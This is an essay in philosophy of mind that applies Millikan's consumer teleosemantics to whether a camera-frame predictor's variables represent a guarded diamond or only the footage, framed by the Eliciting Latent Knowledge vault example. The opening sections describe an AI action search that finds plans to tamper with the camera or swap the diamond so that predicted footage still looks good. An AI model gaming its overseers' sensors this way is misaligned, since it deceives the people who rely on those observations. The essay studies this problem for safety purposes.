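# Does a network trained only to predict camera frames represent the world or the frames? The answer from consumer-based teleosemantics

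## What is the question, and why does a camera predictor raise it?

According to teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, what an internal state represents depends on what the state is for. Philosophers developed these theories with animals and people in mind, but parts of a neural network also have functions, so we can ask what the theories imply about networks. A network trained only to predict camera footage is an awkward case because its training rewards only accurate pictures, but to predict them accurately it may have to keep track of the things in front of the camera. The question is whether its internal states represent those things or the pictures.

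The best-known version of the case comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which looks for ways to make powerful AI systems safe. The report describes an imaginary vault that guards a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the devices, so an AI system works them. The system includes a network that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge some of these predictions, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage the judges would approve of.

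The search might find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage would look excellent in either case, even though the diamond would be gone. Alignment Research Center's later post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where the diamond "actually" remains from cases where it only appears to.

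Extra cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system could find plans that fool those too. They would rather use information the network has already computed. If it correctly predicts a diamond on screen because someone is going to interfere with the camera, they argue, the interference must show up somewhere in its intermediate computations.

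### What the network learns from

A *predictor*, in what follows, is a network whose only training is to forecast future sensor readings, here camera frames. Roboticists already build networks close to the one in the vault. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftWorld*, give their network the recent frames and a run of proposed actions, and it forecasts the frames that would follow. For a single step ahead the task comes to

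$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = W(\text{recent frames},\, a_t),$$

where *W* is the network, *a* is an action the robot might take at time *t*, *o* is a camera frame, and the hat marks a forecast. They also used the network to choose actions. On a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, checking proposed moves against the network's forecasts before making them raised the overlap between block and target from 0.635 to 0.772. That is roughly the vault's arrangement, with lower stakes.

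Training such a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of it influences another. After each forecast the training procedure computes a *loss*, a single number for how far the forecast missed. The simplest choice is squared error:

$$L = \lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

with the predicted frame first and the frame the camera really recorded second. Take each pixel, subtract the recorded brightness from the predicted brightness, square the difference, and add up the results. A pixel predicted at 0.7 and recorded at 0.9 adds 0.04. The procedure then nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the total smaller, and moves on to the next piece of footage.

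Working systems often use more elaborate measures. Lu and colleagues treat squared error as a special case of their loss, which also takes account of the other forecasts the network generates for the same moment. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) describes a video predictor that learns by minimising the discrepancy between predicted and real frames, and then scores its forecasts with several measures of visual similarity. These differences matter little here, because all of these methods compare something computed from predicted frames with something computed from recorded ones, and none of them has a term for what was in the room. If two situations produce the same frames, the same forecast gets the same loss in both, whatever has happened to the diamond.

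To turn incoming footage into a forecast, the network computes many intermediate quantities, which its later parts use. A *variable* is any one of these quantities, whether it is a single unit, a direction in the network's activity, or a whole pattern of activity. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first working out what is happening and then deriving the video from that. In the simplified network they analyse, the intermediate quantities can range from high-level ones, such as whether the diamond is in the room, to low-level ones, such as the voltage on a wire.

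Experiments on whether real networks contain a variable that corresponds to a particular object have given mixed results. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) rendered short clips in which an opaque box closes over a ball, and ran them through V-JEPA 2. This video model has an encoder, which turns footage into internal activity, and a prediction stage, which fills in the activity for regions the encoder has not seen. (V-JEPA 2 predicts features rather than pixels, so it is related to the vault's predictor but is not an instance of it.) Using a probe, a simple readout fitted to a network's activity, they could tell from the encoder whether the closed box held a ball, with accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00 over the next 3.5 seconds. When applied to the prediction stage's output for the same region, the same probe detected the ball in 2% of scenes about half a second after the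 box closed, and in none after that. VideoMAE, which does reconstruct pixels, retained almost no information about a hidden object.

So we can't assume that a given predictor has a variable for the diamond. The philosophical question starts once we suppose that it has one, or something that looks like one.

### Content and error

Suppose a researcher finds a variable that is on when a diamond is in the vault and off otherwise, and labels it "diamond present". The researcher supplied that label, but does the variable itself represent that the diamond is present?

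Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains why the label cannot settle this. An English sentence has its meaning because English speakers connect it with certain thoughts. If those thoughts also had meaning only because further thoughts interpreted them, the explanation would never end. So there must be some states that represent without anyone interpreting them. Whether a predictor's variable is such a state, and what it represents if it is, must depend on facts about the network and its history, not on how we label it.

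The *content* of a state is what it represents, or more exactly the condition under which it is correct. Papineau's example is the sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris", which is true if Elvis went there and false otherwise. We give the content of a variable in the same way, by completing the sentence "This variable, when on, is correct if and only if …".

A state *misrepresents* when it occurs and that condition does not hold. A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, and the obvious first theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, does not. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. On the causal theory, because a fox has now caused the belief, beliefs of that type are about foxes as well as cats. Joan's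 belief then means something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Whatever causes an apparent mistake becomes part of the content, so the state is never mistaken. In the vault example, if a photograph of the diamond switched the variable on even once, the theory would imply that the variable had been about diamonds or photographs of diamonds all along.

An apparent mistake can also disappear in a second way, which matters more for the predictor. Information about an object reaches a perceiver through a chain of intermediaries. Light bounces off a chair, forms an image on the retina, and sets nerve cells firing. The links near the perceiver are *proximal*, and the chair at the far end is *distal*. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects and their properties, not light waves or retinal images.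 This is hard to dispute, since people walk over to the chair and sit on it. But a perceptual state that correlates with the chair also correlates with the light from it, so we need to explain why the state represents the chair and not the light. Philosophers call this the *distality problem*. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* uses the example of a snake, where the problem is to explain why the state is about the snake and not about a snake-shaped impression on the retina.

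Whether a system has made a mistake can depend on what we take it to represent, as some ocean bacteria show. They carry tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters steers them down into the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they swim up and die. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* retells the philosopher Fred Dretske's discussion of this case. Dretske was looking for a mistake in nature and seemed to have found one. If the magnets indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bacteria did receive false information. But if the magnets indicate the local direction of magnetic north, the information was correct and the bacteria were unlucky.

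### Two readings of one variable

The predictor's case is analogous to the bacteria's, with frames in the role of the magnetic field. On the *diamond reading*, the variable represents whether the diamond is there. On the *frames reading*, it represents whether present or future frames show a diamond.

An example, the *vault world*, distinguishes the world from the frames. It has a diamond, a camera, and a picture of the diamond that may cover the lens. D = 1 if the diamond is present and D = 0 if it is absent. S = 1 if the picture covers the lens and S = 0 if nothing does. The frame shows a diamond if D = 1 or S = 1, and otherwise it shows an empty pedestal. Occasionally, a *wipe* removes the picture, which sets S to 0 and leaves D unchanged. D stays constant throughout any stretch of footage considered.

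Suppose the predictor's variable is on and no wipe is due before the next frame. The table gives each reading's verdict in each of the four possible situations.

| Diamond (D) | Picture over lens (S) | Next frame shows | Variable on: diamond reading | Variable on: frames reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a diamond | correct | correct |
| 1 | 1 | a diamond | correct | correct |
| 0 | 1 | a diamond | error | correct |
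| 0 | 0 | an empty pedestal | error | error |

The verdicts differ only in the third row. Suppose someone stole the diamond and covered the lens before the footage began, and nothing in the footage reveals this. The variable is on. The network predicts frames showing a diamond, the camera records such frames, and the loss is exactly as low as it would have been with the diamond on its pedestal. On the diamond reading, the network has made a serious error that its accurate forecast hides, whereas on the frames reading nothing in the network has gone wrong.

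A probe's high accuracy cannot show which of the two readings is right. In Xie and Alanwar's clips, a box held a ball only where earlier frames had shown the box closing over one, so we should expect high accuracy whether the encoder's activity represents the ball or what the earlier frames looked like. More clips of the same kind would not help. Even a clip from the third row, in which the variable does not match the diamond, would show only the mismatch, not whether it was a mistake.

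### Why the answer might matter

Christiano and colleagues want to attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that would use what the predictor has already computed to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. This assumes that some variable in the predictor is about the diamond. If the frames reading is right for every variable the reporter might consult, even a perfectly faithful translation of the network's states would give the owner only information about the footage, which the forecast had already provided. If the reporter answered "yes" when the pedestal was empty, its answer would be a true statement about the frames that the owner had mistaken for a statement about the diamond.

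In ordinary operation, a variable that reliably goes on and off with the diamond seems useful whatever it represents, so an engineer may say that its content doesn't matter. But the owner most needs an answer in the third row, where that reliable connection has failed, and past correlation doesn't settle whether the variable was supposed to track the diamond or the picture. Knowing what the variable represents would let us say what counts as a mistake in the network, but that knowledge alone would not let us predict how the network will behave or make the variable easier to find.

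Christiano and colleagues regard the facts in question, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera, as straightforward and not philosophically fraught. They do not formally define what it is for a network to know something, but they list signs that together strongly suggest knowledge. One sign is that some feature of the network's computation is robustly correlated with the fact in the world, and that this correlation is responsible for the network's lower loss.

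They are surely right that there is a plain fact about whether the diamond is in the vault. But this sign does not settle whether a variable is *about* the diamond. A variable that correlates with the diamond's presence nearly always correlates with frames that show a diamond too. It lowers the loss by helping to predict those frames, so both correlations can partly explain why the loss falls.

To decide whether the network represents the world or the frames, we need an account of what determines content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which extends the philosophical debate to machine learning, agrees with teleosemantics on one point: content depends on what a system is set up to do with a state, not only on what produces the state. Ruth Millikan's theory turns this idea into a rule we can apply to a particular variable, based on what the users of a state need in order to succeed.

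## How does a consumer theory fix what a state represents?

Millikan published her theory in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), gave a shorter version in "Biosemantics" (1989) and developed it further in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004). On this theory, every representation has a *producer*, the system that makes it, and a *consumer*, the system that responds to it. To find out what a representation is about, we ask what its consumer is for, and then what the world had to be like for the consumer to succeed in the past.

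We can set the theory out as a procedure:

1. Find the producer and the consumer of the state.
2. Find the effect that explains why consumers of this kind still exist.
3. Look at the past occasions on which consumers achieved that effect.
4. Ask which correspondence between states and conditions in the world explains the bulk of those successes.
5. Read the content off that correspondence. A state is correct when the condition paired with it holds.

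### Proper functions

The second step relies on a historical notion of function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. Hearts exist today because our ancestors' hearts kept them alive by pumping blood, and the noise played no part in that. Millikan calls such an effect a *proper function*. Her article "In Defense of Proper Functions" (1989) gives two ways for a thing to have one. It may be a copy of earlier things and exist because they had the effect. Or it may come from a device that already has that function and normally performs it by making things of this sort.

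The second way allows new things to have functions. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, give the example of a chameleon, whose colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching its skin to whatever surface it is on. If the mechanism produces a pattern that no chameleon has had before, that pattern still has the function of hiding this chameleon from predators. The same goes for learned states and for beliefs nobody has held before.

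A thing can have a function without performing it, as a damaged heart does, and some functions are rarely performed. The function of a sperm's tail is to propel the sperm into an egg, but most sperm never get near one. Millikan therefore distinguishes what is usual from what is *Normal*. A Normal condition is one that explains how things of a kind performed their function on the past occasions that led to the kind surviving. The presence of an egg is a Normal condition for sperm.

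### Beavers and bees

A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The slapping beaver is the producer, and the beavers that hear it are the consumers. Diving helped beavers survive by getting them away from danger, so it helped only when there was danger at the time and place of the slap. When there was no danger, diving wasted energy. So a slap is correct if there is danger at that time and place, and false otherwise.

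This derivation doesn't require slaps to be reliable. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that, on Millikan's theory, a state can represent a condition even if it has never guaranteed that condition. Slaps only had to coincide with danger often enough for diving to benefit the beavers. Shea (2008), reviewing *Varieties of Meaning*, notes that failing to avoid a predator is so harmful that animals do well to act on signs that only make a predator more likely. A slap would still mean danger even if a colony dived at several false alarms for every real one.

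When an animal has several signals, the different responses to them can show how their contents differ. Papineau describes vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each response suits a different threat, so the calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively.

Bee dances have a richer structure. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance at the hive, and the bees watching it then fly out to look for food. Part of the dance, the waggle run, varies in direction and length, and the direction and length of the flights normally vary with it. We therefore have a whole family of successes to explain. The explanation is that nectar lay where the dance, together with a fixed rule, placed it. Write *a* for the direction of the run and *ℓ* for its length. The rule then has the form

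$$\text{dance }(a,\ell)\text{ is correct} \iff \text{there is nectar in direction } f(a) \text{ at distance } g(\ell),$$

where *f* and *g* are the same for all the dances of a species. Millikan calls this kind of systematic correspondence a *mapping rule*. Because it covers every possible combination of direction and length, it gives a content even to a dance that no bee has performed before.

Bees can also find nectar by luck. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, a reply to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke first published in 1995, Millikan (2021) imagines several ways. There might be nectar somewhere along the route, or a strong wind might blow the bees off course and onto some flowers. The owner of a bee trap might be waiting at the indicated spot to carry them to a better site. None of this would affect what the dance means, even if a few ancestors of today's bees had found nectar that way.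 The explanation we want has to cover most past successes in the same way, and each lucky success needs a separate explanation. So a dance that indicates an empty field is false even if the bees that follow it come home with nectar.

### Why the frog's state is not about its retina

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, a state occurs in its visual system and its tongue shoots out. The visual system is the state's producer, and the prey-catching system, which works the tongue, is its consumer. Frogs still have this prey-catching system because it fed their ancestors when the tongue caught food. The state's content is therefore something like "frog food here now".

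On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means "there is food here now", because flies helped frogs by being food. It doesn't mean "small, dark, moving thing here now", because those features explain why the state occurs but not why the catch nourished the frog. If a frog swallows a small, dark, moving pellet, it gets no nourishment and the state was false, even though the visual system responded as it always does. "There is a fly here" is also wrong, because any other edible insect would have fed the frog just as well.

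The procedure also excludes the proximal signals because, as *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* argues, neither retinal images nor reflected light feed a frog.

But every past success involved a retinal image as well as food, since without the image the frog's tongue would have stayed in its mouth. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, gives a reason to leave the image out of the explanation of the frog's success. When we work out what a state represents, we hold fixed that the state has occurred, and then ask what else the consumer's success depended on. This excludes any condition that mattered only because it brought the state about, such as the retinal image.

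When the frog's state is on, the frog's success depends on whether food is there, not on the image on its retina. If a stray nerve discharge sets off the state with no image on the retina, the frog still catches food if some happens to be in the right place. If a pellet produces the usual image, the frog catches no food even though the image is there.

There is a reason to read the explanation this way, beyond the fact that it gives the right answer. The producer affects the consumer only through the state, so a state that corresponds to the world in the right way serves the consumer equally well however it came about. Ryder and colleagues report an example of Millikan's in which someone infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Dan Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. If the believer wants to talk to him, the belief is as useful as it would be if they had seen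 him go in.

For animals, this is a strong answer to the distality problem. Dretske, Neander and Schulte look for answers in how states are produced or acquired, whereas Millikan's answer relies on the fact that frogs live on food. It needs that fact because the prey-catching system's function is to get food into the frog, so its success depends on what is in the pond. If another consumer's whole function were fulfilled once a certain pattern of light reached a retina, the same procedure would give the states it uses a proximal content.

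Artiga accepts that Millikan's theory excludes the light pattern, but he argues that it doesn't determine which of the object's properties a state represents. In his example, dragonflies have neurons that fire when a small target moves in a particular direction and that guide the insect towards its prey. Catching a mosquito is a success partly because the mosquito is nutritious, small enough and not poisonous, and Millikan's procedure doesn't determine which of these properties the neurons represent. This is a gap in the theory, but it matters less for the vault, because all these candidates are properties of the mosquito, and our question is whether a state represents the object or the signals from it.

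### Oxygen and infected flies

The frog's past successes also depended on oxygen and gravity. Unlike the retinal image, these still affect success when we hold the state fixed, since a frog without oxygen won't benefit from its meal. So the state may seem to mean "frog food here, and enough oxygen".

One reply is that only conditions specific to a state belong to its content. Frogs need oxygen whether the state is on or off, and it is normally present in both cases, so it isn't specific to the state. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits this reply to Shea and Bergman, and reports that Millikan seems to prefer another, which appeals to the mapping rule. The time and place of a beaver's slap vary with the time and place of danger, but nothing about the slap varies with the oxygen supply. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan makes the same point about bees and the weather. Bees can't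 fly to nectar in a storm, but the dancers can't systematically vary their dances with the weather, and the watching bees couldn't use such a variation. Either reply is enough to exclude oxygen from the content.

A frog that eats an infected fly may fall ill, so past catches helped frogs only when the food was healthy. Neander argued that Millikan's theory therefore gives the state an absurdly specific content, such as "food that is not infected", with further clauses for every other danger, including a nearby crow. We can't dismiss infection as we dismissed oxygen, because whether a given fly is infected is not a standing feature of the pond.

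Millikan replies that the frog's state could represent uninfected food only if the visual system had the function of producing states that correspond to uninfected food. This would require the light reaching the frog's eye to carry information about infection, and she holds that it doesn't. She defines a function as something that earlier members of a kind actually did, so a producer can't have the function of making its states correspond to a condition unless earlier producers had a systematic way of doing so, at least in some circumstances.

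This principle is plausible, but it doesn't clearly exclude infection while allowing food. A frog's eye doesn't detect nourishment either. It responds to small, dark, moving things, which in a frog's pond are often food. If most flies there are healthy, these things are often healthy food too. To keep "food" and exclude "uninfected", Millikan needs a more exact account of the information that the light carries. The philosopher Manolo Martínez, among others, has contested her reply.

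Millikan also uses the same principle to answer what Peacocke called the problem of reduced content. Peacocke asked why, if a belief's content depends on what makes it useful, the belief isn't just about those consequences of its truth that will affect the believer. For example, some stars may be so distant that nothing about them can ever reach us, so whether a belief about all stars is true of them makes no difference to anyone's success. Millikan answers that people have no systematic way of making their beliefs vary with whichever consequences will later affect them, and that such beliefs would be useless to their consumers. The mapping rule for beliefs about all the members of a group comes from everyday cases. When I believe that all the cookies I made are gone, every cookie matters to whether the belief is useful, and the same rule then applies to stars.

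Peacocke's worry resembles the frames reading, on which the variable represents only the effects of the diamond that reach the camera. But Millikan's answer relies on what humans can do and what is useful to them. Training rewards a predictor for anticipating what will reach its camera, so we can't assume the same answer works for it.

### The kimu

In the frog's case, what triggers the state and what the state represents are usually features of the same insect. In 1992, Paul Pietroski invented a case where they are much less closely connected. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because the kimu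 that have it are on the hill at that time.

B protected the kimu because it led them to places without snorf. Seeing red did not in itself protect them. On Millikan's theory, B therefore means something like "no snorf this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. This holds even if no living kimu has met a snorf or could recognise one. Pietroski finds this result unbelievable, and points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go towards it.

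Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a tortoise can represent something as food even though being nutritious is invisible and so can't trigger a visual state. We should therefore distinguish the property a state represents from the property that causes it. Ryder and colleagues report her further point that a belief about the future isn't caused by what it is about, though the two may share a cause. She thinks the kimu seem strange partly because the story attributes to the whole creature a content that belongs only to a part of it.

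Another objection comes from the science of vision. Neander argues that, according to mainstream theories of perception, the visual system represents surface features, such as shape and colour, before it represents deeper properties, such as being food. In simple cases like the frog's, Millikan's theory seems to leave out that earlier stage. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes judging theories of content by an empirical test instead of by our intuitions about frogs. This objection is more serious than the red flag because it concerns whether Millikan's contents help explain how real animals see.

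If we nevertheless accept Millikan's verdict on the kimu, a variable's content depends on how its correspondence with the world has helped its consumer, not on what switches it on. A variable in a predictor could therefore respond to patterns of pixels and represent a diamond, or switch on whenever there is a diamond and represent only pixels.

### How much does the producer matter?

Many critics have taken Millikan to hold a pure consumer theory, on which a state needs a producer to be a representation, but only the consumer determines what it represents. Parts of her early work, especially "Biosemantics", suggest this. But in *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan says she suppressed the producer's role in "Biosemantics" because the article's main task was to distinguish her theory from causal and informational ones. She says the role "lay on the surface" in chapter 6 of her 1984 book.

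Millikan's later work gives producers more attention. *Varieties of Meaning* includes a detailed account of natural information, such as the information a footprint carries about the animal that made it. Dretske had required a perfect correlation between a sign and what it signifies. As Shea explains, Millikan allows imperfect correlations that hold only in a limited area for a limited time, because these are the ones animals can usually rely on. In a 2017 book, she argues that representations produced in the Normal way always carry natural information about what they represent.

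Even so, Millikan denies that carrying information is what representations are for, because a function is an effect, while the information a state carries depends on its causes and its present relations to other things. Shea wanted teleosemantics to also require that simple representations carry information about what they represent. Millikan replied that natural information is needed to explain the inputs to simple representational systems, but that we don't have to mention it when we explain an animal's success by the truth of its representations. Philosophers still dispute whether her later emphasis on information adds something to the original theory or only makes it more explicit.

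The infected fly shows why the dispute matters. A pure consumer theory has no obvious way to keep "uninfected" out of the content, while a theory that also looks at the producer has at least the beginnings of one. In what follows, *the consumer theory* therefore means the version with a requirement on the producer, which Millikan endorses. On this version, a state *R* is correct if and only if the condition *m*(*R*) holds, where *m* is a mapping rule that satisfies two requirements:

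- **Consumer:** across the bulk of past successes, the fact that *m*(*R*) held when *R* occurred helps to explain, in the same way each time, how the consumer performed its proper function.
- **Producer:** past producers had a systematic way of making their states correspond to conditions according to *m*, at least in some circumstances.

The producer and the consumer can meet both requirements without being separate pieces of machinery. Peter Godfrey-Smith has questioned whether brains divide neatly into producers and consumers, citing research on rats' internal maps suggesting that nothing distinct from the map reads it. Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan agrees, and says that producers and consumers can share parts and that one system can do several jobs at once. So the theory doesn't exclude neural networks merely because the same units both respond to earlier activity and contribute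 to later activity. To apply it to the variable labelled "diamond present", we need to know which later parts of the network use that variable, and whether training has given those parts a proper function.

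## Can training give a network's variables functions, and what uses them?

On the consumer theory, a state has content only if whatever uses it has a proper function. The frog's prey-catching system got its function over many generations of frogs. A predictor has no ancestors, and its history is a long series of small numerical adjustments, so we need to know what one adjustment involves before we can say whether it gives anything a function.

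### One step of gradient descent

Take a network with only two weights. The weight *u* turns an input pixel *x* into a variable *v*, and the weight *w* turns *v* into a predicted pixel:

$$v = u\,x, \qquad \hat{o} = w\,v.$$

Suppose *x* = 1, *u* = 1 and *w* = 0.7, so the network predicts 0.7. The camera records 0.9, and the squared error is 0.04. The *gradient* gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly:

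$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2(\hat{o}-o)\,v = -0.4, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = 2(\hat{o}-o)\,w\,x = -0.28.$$

Both numbers are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss. *Gradient descent* moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. If we multiply the gradient by a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 0.7 to 0.74 and *u* from 1 to 1.028. The forecast for the same pixel is now about 0.761, and the loss is about 0.019.

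Large networks have billions of weights, but the step is the same. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient for all the weights at once.

This procedure calculates which change would help and makes it, without ever building a second network, comparing the two and discarding the worse one. The gradient for *u* contains *w*, and the gradient for *w* contains *v*, which *u* helped to produce. So the part that makes the variable and the part that uses it adjust to each other at every step.

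### Does this count as selection?

Papineau once suggested that the learning processes by which we acquire beliefs are selection processes, and so can give beliefs functions. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and selection*, considers two ways of developing this idea and rejects both. She thinks selection requires reproduction. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, retell her example of someone who weighs two hypotheses, accepts one and drops the other. The accepted hypothesis has persisted but hasn't reproduced.

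Gradient descent isn't selection by this standard, because it changes weights without reproducing them. If a weight *w* goes from 0.7 to 0.74, it seems more natural to say that one weight has changed than to call the new value the offspring of the old one. Artiga, in *Learning and Selection Processes* (2010), is more willing to find reproduction in learning.

If engineers train ten predictors and then copy the most accurate one, the parts of the copies exist because of what the original's parts did, so they might have functions even if functions require copying. But it would be strange if a predictor's variables began to represent things only when someone copied the network.

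Garson and Papineau drop the copying requirement and hold that *differential retention* is enough. On this view, a thing can acquire a function because it lasted while others in the same population did not. They imagine a rat that meets edible red things and inedible blue things. One connection in its brain makes it eat when it sees red, and another makes it eat when it sees blue. Only eating the red things brings a reward, so the brain keeps the first connection and eliminates the second. The surviving connection has the function of causing feeding because that effect led to its survival.

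Kingsbury objects that retention is too weak a condition for having a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that brain connections compete, whereas one rock's erosion makes no difference to how long its neighbours last. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) describes the evidence for this competition from experiments on kittens. Normally about 80% of the cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If a kitten spends its first months with one eye covered, most cells end up responding only to the other eye. Kittens raised in the dark keep largely normal connections from both eyes, so the covered eye's connections were lost because the active eye's displaced them, not through disuse.

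Garson contrasts this with *neural construction*, in which the brain strengthens connections or grows new ones where there is activity, without the connections competing. He thinks construction alone doesn't give anything a function. A connection that becomes stronger because it is active, and more active because it is stronger, merely perpetuates itself, like a stick that a stream pins against a rock.

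Gradient descent resembles construction in that it strengthens weights in a calculated direction and need not eliminate any. But each change depends on the weight's effect on the loss, not just on whether the weight is active, and that effect depends on the other weights. In the example above, if a second variable had already supplied the missing 0.2, the gradients for *u* and *w* would both have been zero. Many training set-ups also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss, which comes close to competition for survival. Garson offers his account as a theory of biological functions, so applying it to a predictor extends it, but the features that distinguish synapses from rocks are present here too.

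Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs neither reproduction nor a population. He imagines a single lock with 23 letter wheels. Spinning every wheel once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a particular phrase, but leaving each wheel alone once it showed the right letter would reduce that to about ten minutes. For this kind of selection, Arthur requires that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. His examples include neural networks.

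A predictor fits most of this well. With squared error, the gradient shrinks as the forecast improves, so weights that predict well change more slowly. Each state also resembles the last because the steps are small. Random variation is harder to find. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) points to the random weights at the start of training and treats gradient descent as a highly directed form of selection among them. After that, however, the gradient sets the direction of change.

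This difference from Darwinian selection matters less here than it may seem. A function is an effect that explains why something is there. When mutations are random, selection explains only which of them survived. In training, the loss also determines which changes occur, so a weight's effect on the loss explains more about why the weight has its value.

### Functions from learning and from the training procedure

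Dretske, Papineau and Shea all allow learning to ground functions. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, for Dretske, conditioning recruits an internal state to do a job. But not all learning depends on its results. Garson and Papineau note that when a dog learns that a bell precedes food, connections form between neurons that fire together, whatever effect this has. They therefore hold that such connections have only the functions they derive from the evolved learning mechanism. Gradient descent does depend on results, like a rat's learning from reward, because the error in a forecast determines how the weights change.

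The predictor still differs from the rat, whose connection grew stronger after it ate. The predictor's weight moved to 0.74 because of what a higher value *would* do, before it had done it. If functions depend on effects that things have actually had, a single training step can't create one. But as training continues, a weight that has settled near its final value has contributed to a great many forecasts, and the procedure would have moved it if it had made them worse. Its past effects then help to explain why it has stayed near that value.

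I think the case for functions in a trained predictor is fairly good, if having a function doesn't require copying. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the corresponding case for language models, claiming that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss during training. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* begins a similar project for Word2Vec, which turns words into lists of numbers. A single weight has a function only as part of such a configuration, because its contribution depends on the weights around it. A variable's state changes with the footage, so training retains the weights that produce the state and respond to it, rather than the state itself. The state gets its function from those weights, as the frog's visual state does from the frog's visual system.

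A variable could also have what Millikan calls a derived function, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does. It would inherit this function from the training procedure that produced it, provided that the procedure itself has a function, perhaps from its designers' intentions. This wouldn't require gradient descent to be a form of selection.

Garson complains that we often can't tell which mechanism a derived function comes from. For example, the part of the brain that responds to written words might get its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking correlations. Similarly, the training procedure's function could be to make networks that forecast frames, or to make networks that help guard a diamond.

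The two accounts can disagree. Garson and Papineau discuss drugs that cause the brain to release dopamine, the chemical that normally strengthens connections after an unexpected reward. The connections that lead someone to the drug persist because they cause this release, although the learning mechanism evolved to favour behaviour that brings real benefits. Garson and Papineau conclude that these connections have the function of getting the drug, even though the evolved mechanism didn't give them that function. If they are right, training can give a predictor's weights the function of lowering the loss, regardless of what else its engineers hoped for.

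### By-products

Training also produces variables that do nothing useful. Suppose a unit *b* has nearly the same inputs as the useful variable *v*, so the two turn on and off together, but nothing later in the network uses *b*. A probe could read the diamond's presence from either.

Like the noise a heart makes, *b* has no function on any of the accounts so far. It had no effect on the forecast, so its effects never explained why it was copied or retained. It also doesn't inherit a function from the training procedure, because the procedure didn't improve the forecasts by making it. To distinguish *b* from *v*, a researcher would have to change each variable and see whether the forecast changes. This tests the variable's present influence, which is only evidence of the influence it had during training.

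Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, defines function without appealing to history. On his account, a biological function is a stable contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival, and both body parts and artifacts can make such contributions. If the vault's owner connected an alarm to *b* and came to rely on it, *b* might then acquire a function, even though training gave it none. *Rethinking Functions* (2024) presents an argument from critics who doubt that this kind of theory can exclude incidental benefits. For instance, nerve cells give off heat, which may help an animal survive in a cold place. A theory that defines function by selection history excludes this benefit if brains weren't selected for producing heat.

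### A predictor made by chance

Relying on history raises a well-known problem. If lightning struck a swamp and the atoms there happened to form an exact double of a living person, this *swampman* would talk and act like that person. But he would have no evolutionary or personal past, so on a historical theory his thoughts would initially be about nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the general question of whether a system with the right internal organisation but the wrong history can represent anything.

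A random number generator could in principle produce the exact weights of a trained predictor. The two networks would make identical forecasts and give identical probe results, but only the trained network's variables would have functions. A copy of the trained network differs from the randomly generated one because training determined the copy's weights.

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised for a result if some process shaped it for that result. It is structurally optimised for a result if the hypothesis that it is optimised for that result predicts its features well, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised for accuracy, so on this view they can have content, and so can the chance-made predictor's variables. This view also implies that if drifting gas briefly forms the symbols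 "1+1=2", the symbols mean something. Demski regards the choice between the two senses as open. He also reports Papineau's reply that teleosemantics, like the claim that water is H₂O, is about what something actually is, so an imaginary case doesn't refute it.

A defender of the historical view can make this result easier to accept. Demski suggests that swampman's brain would soon begin adjusting his thoughts to fit the world, which would give them a history. Likewise, if engineers went on training the chance-made predictor, its weights would soon have the values they do partly because those values forecast well.

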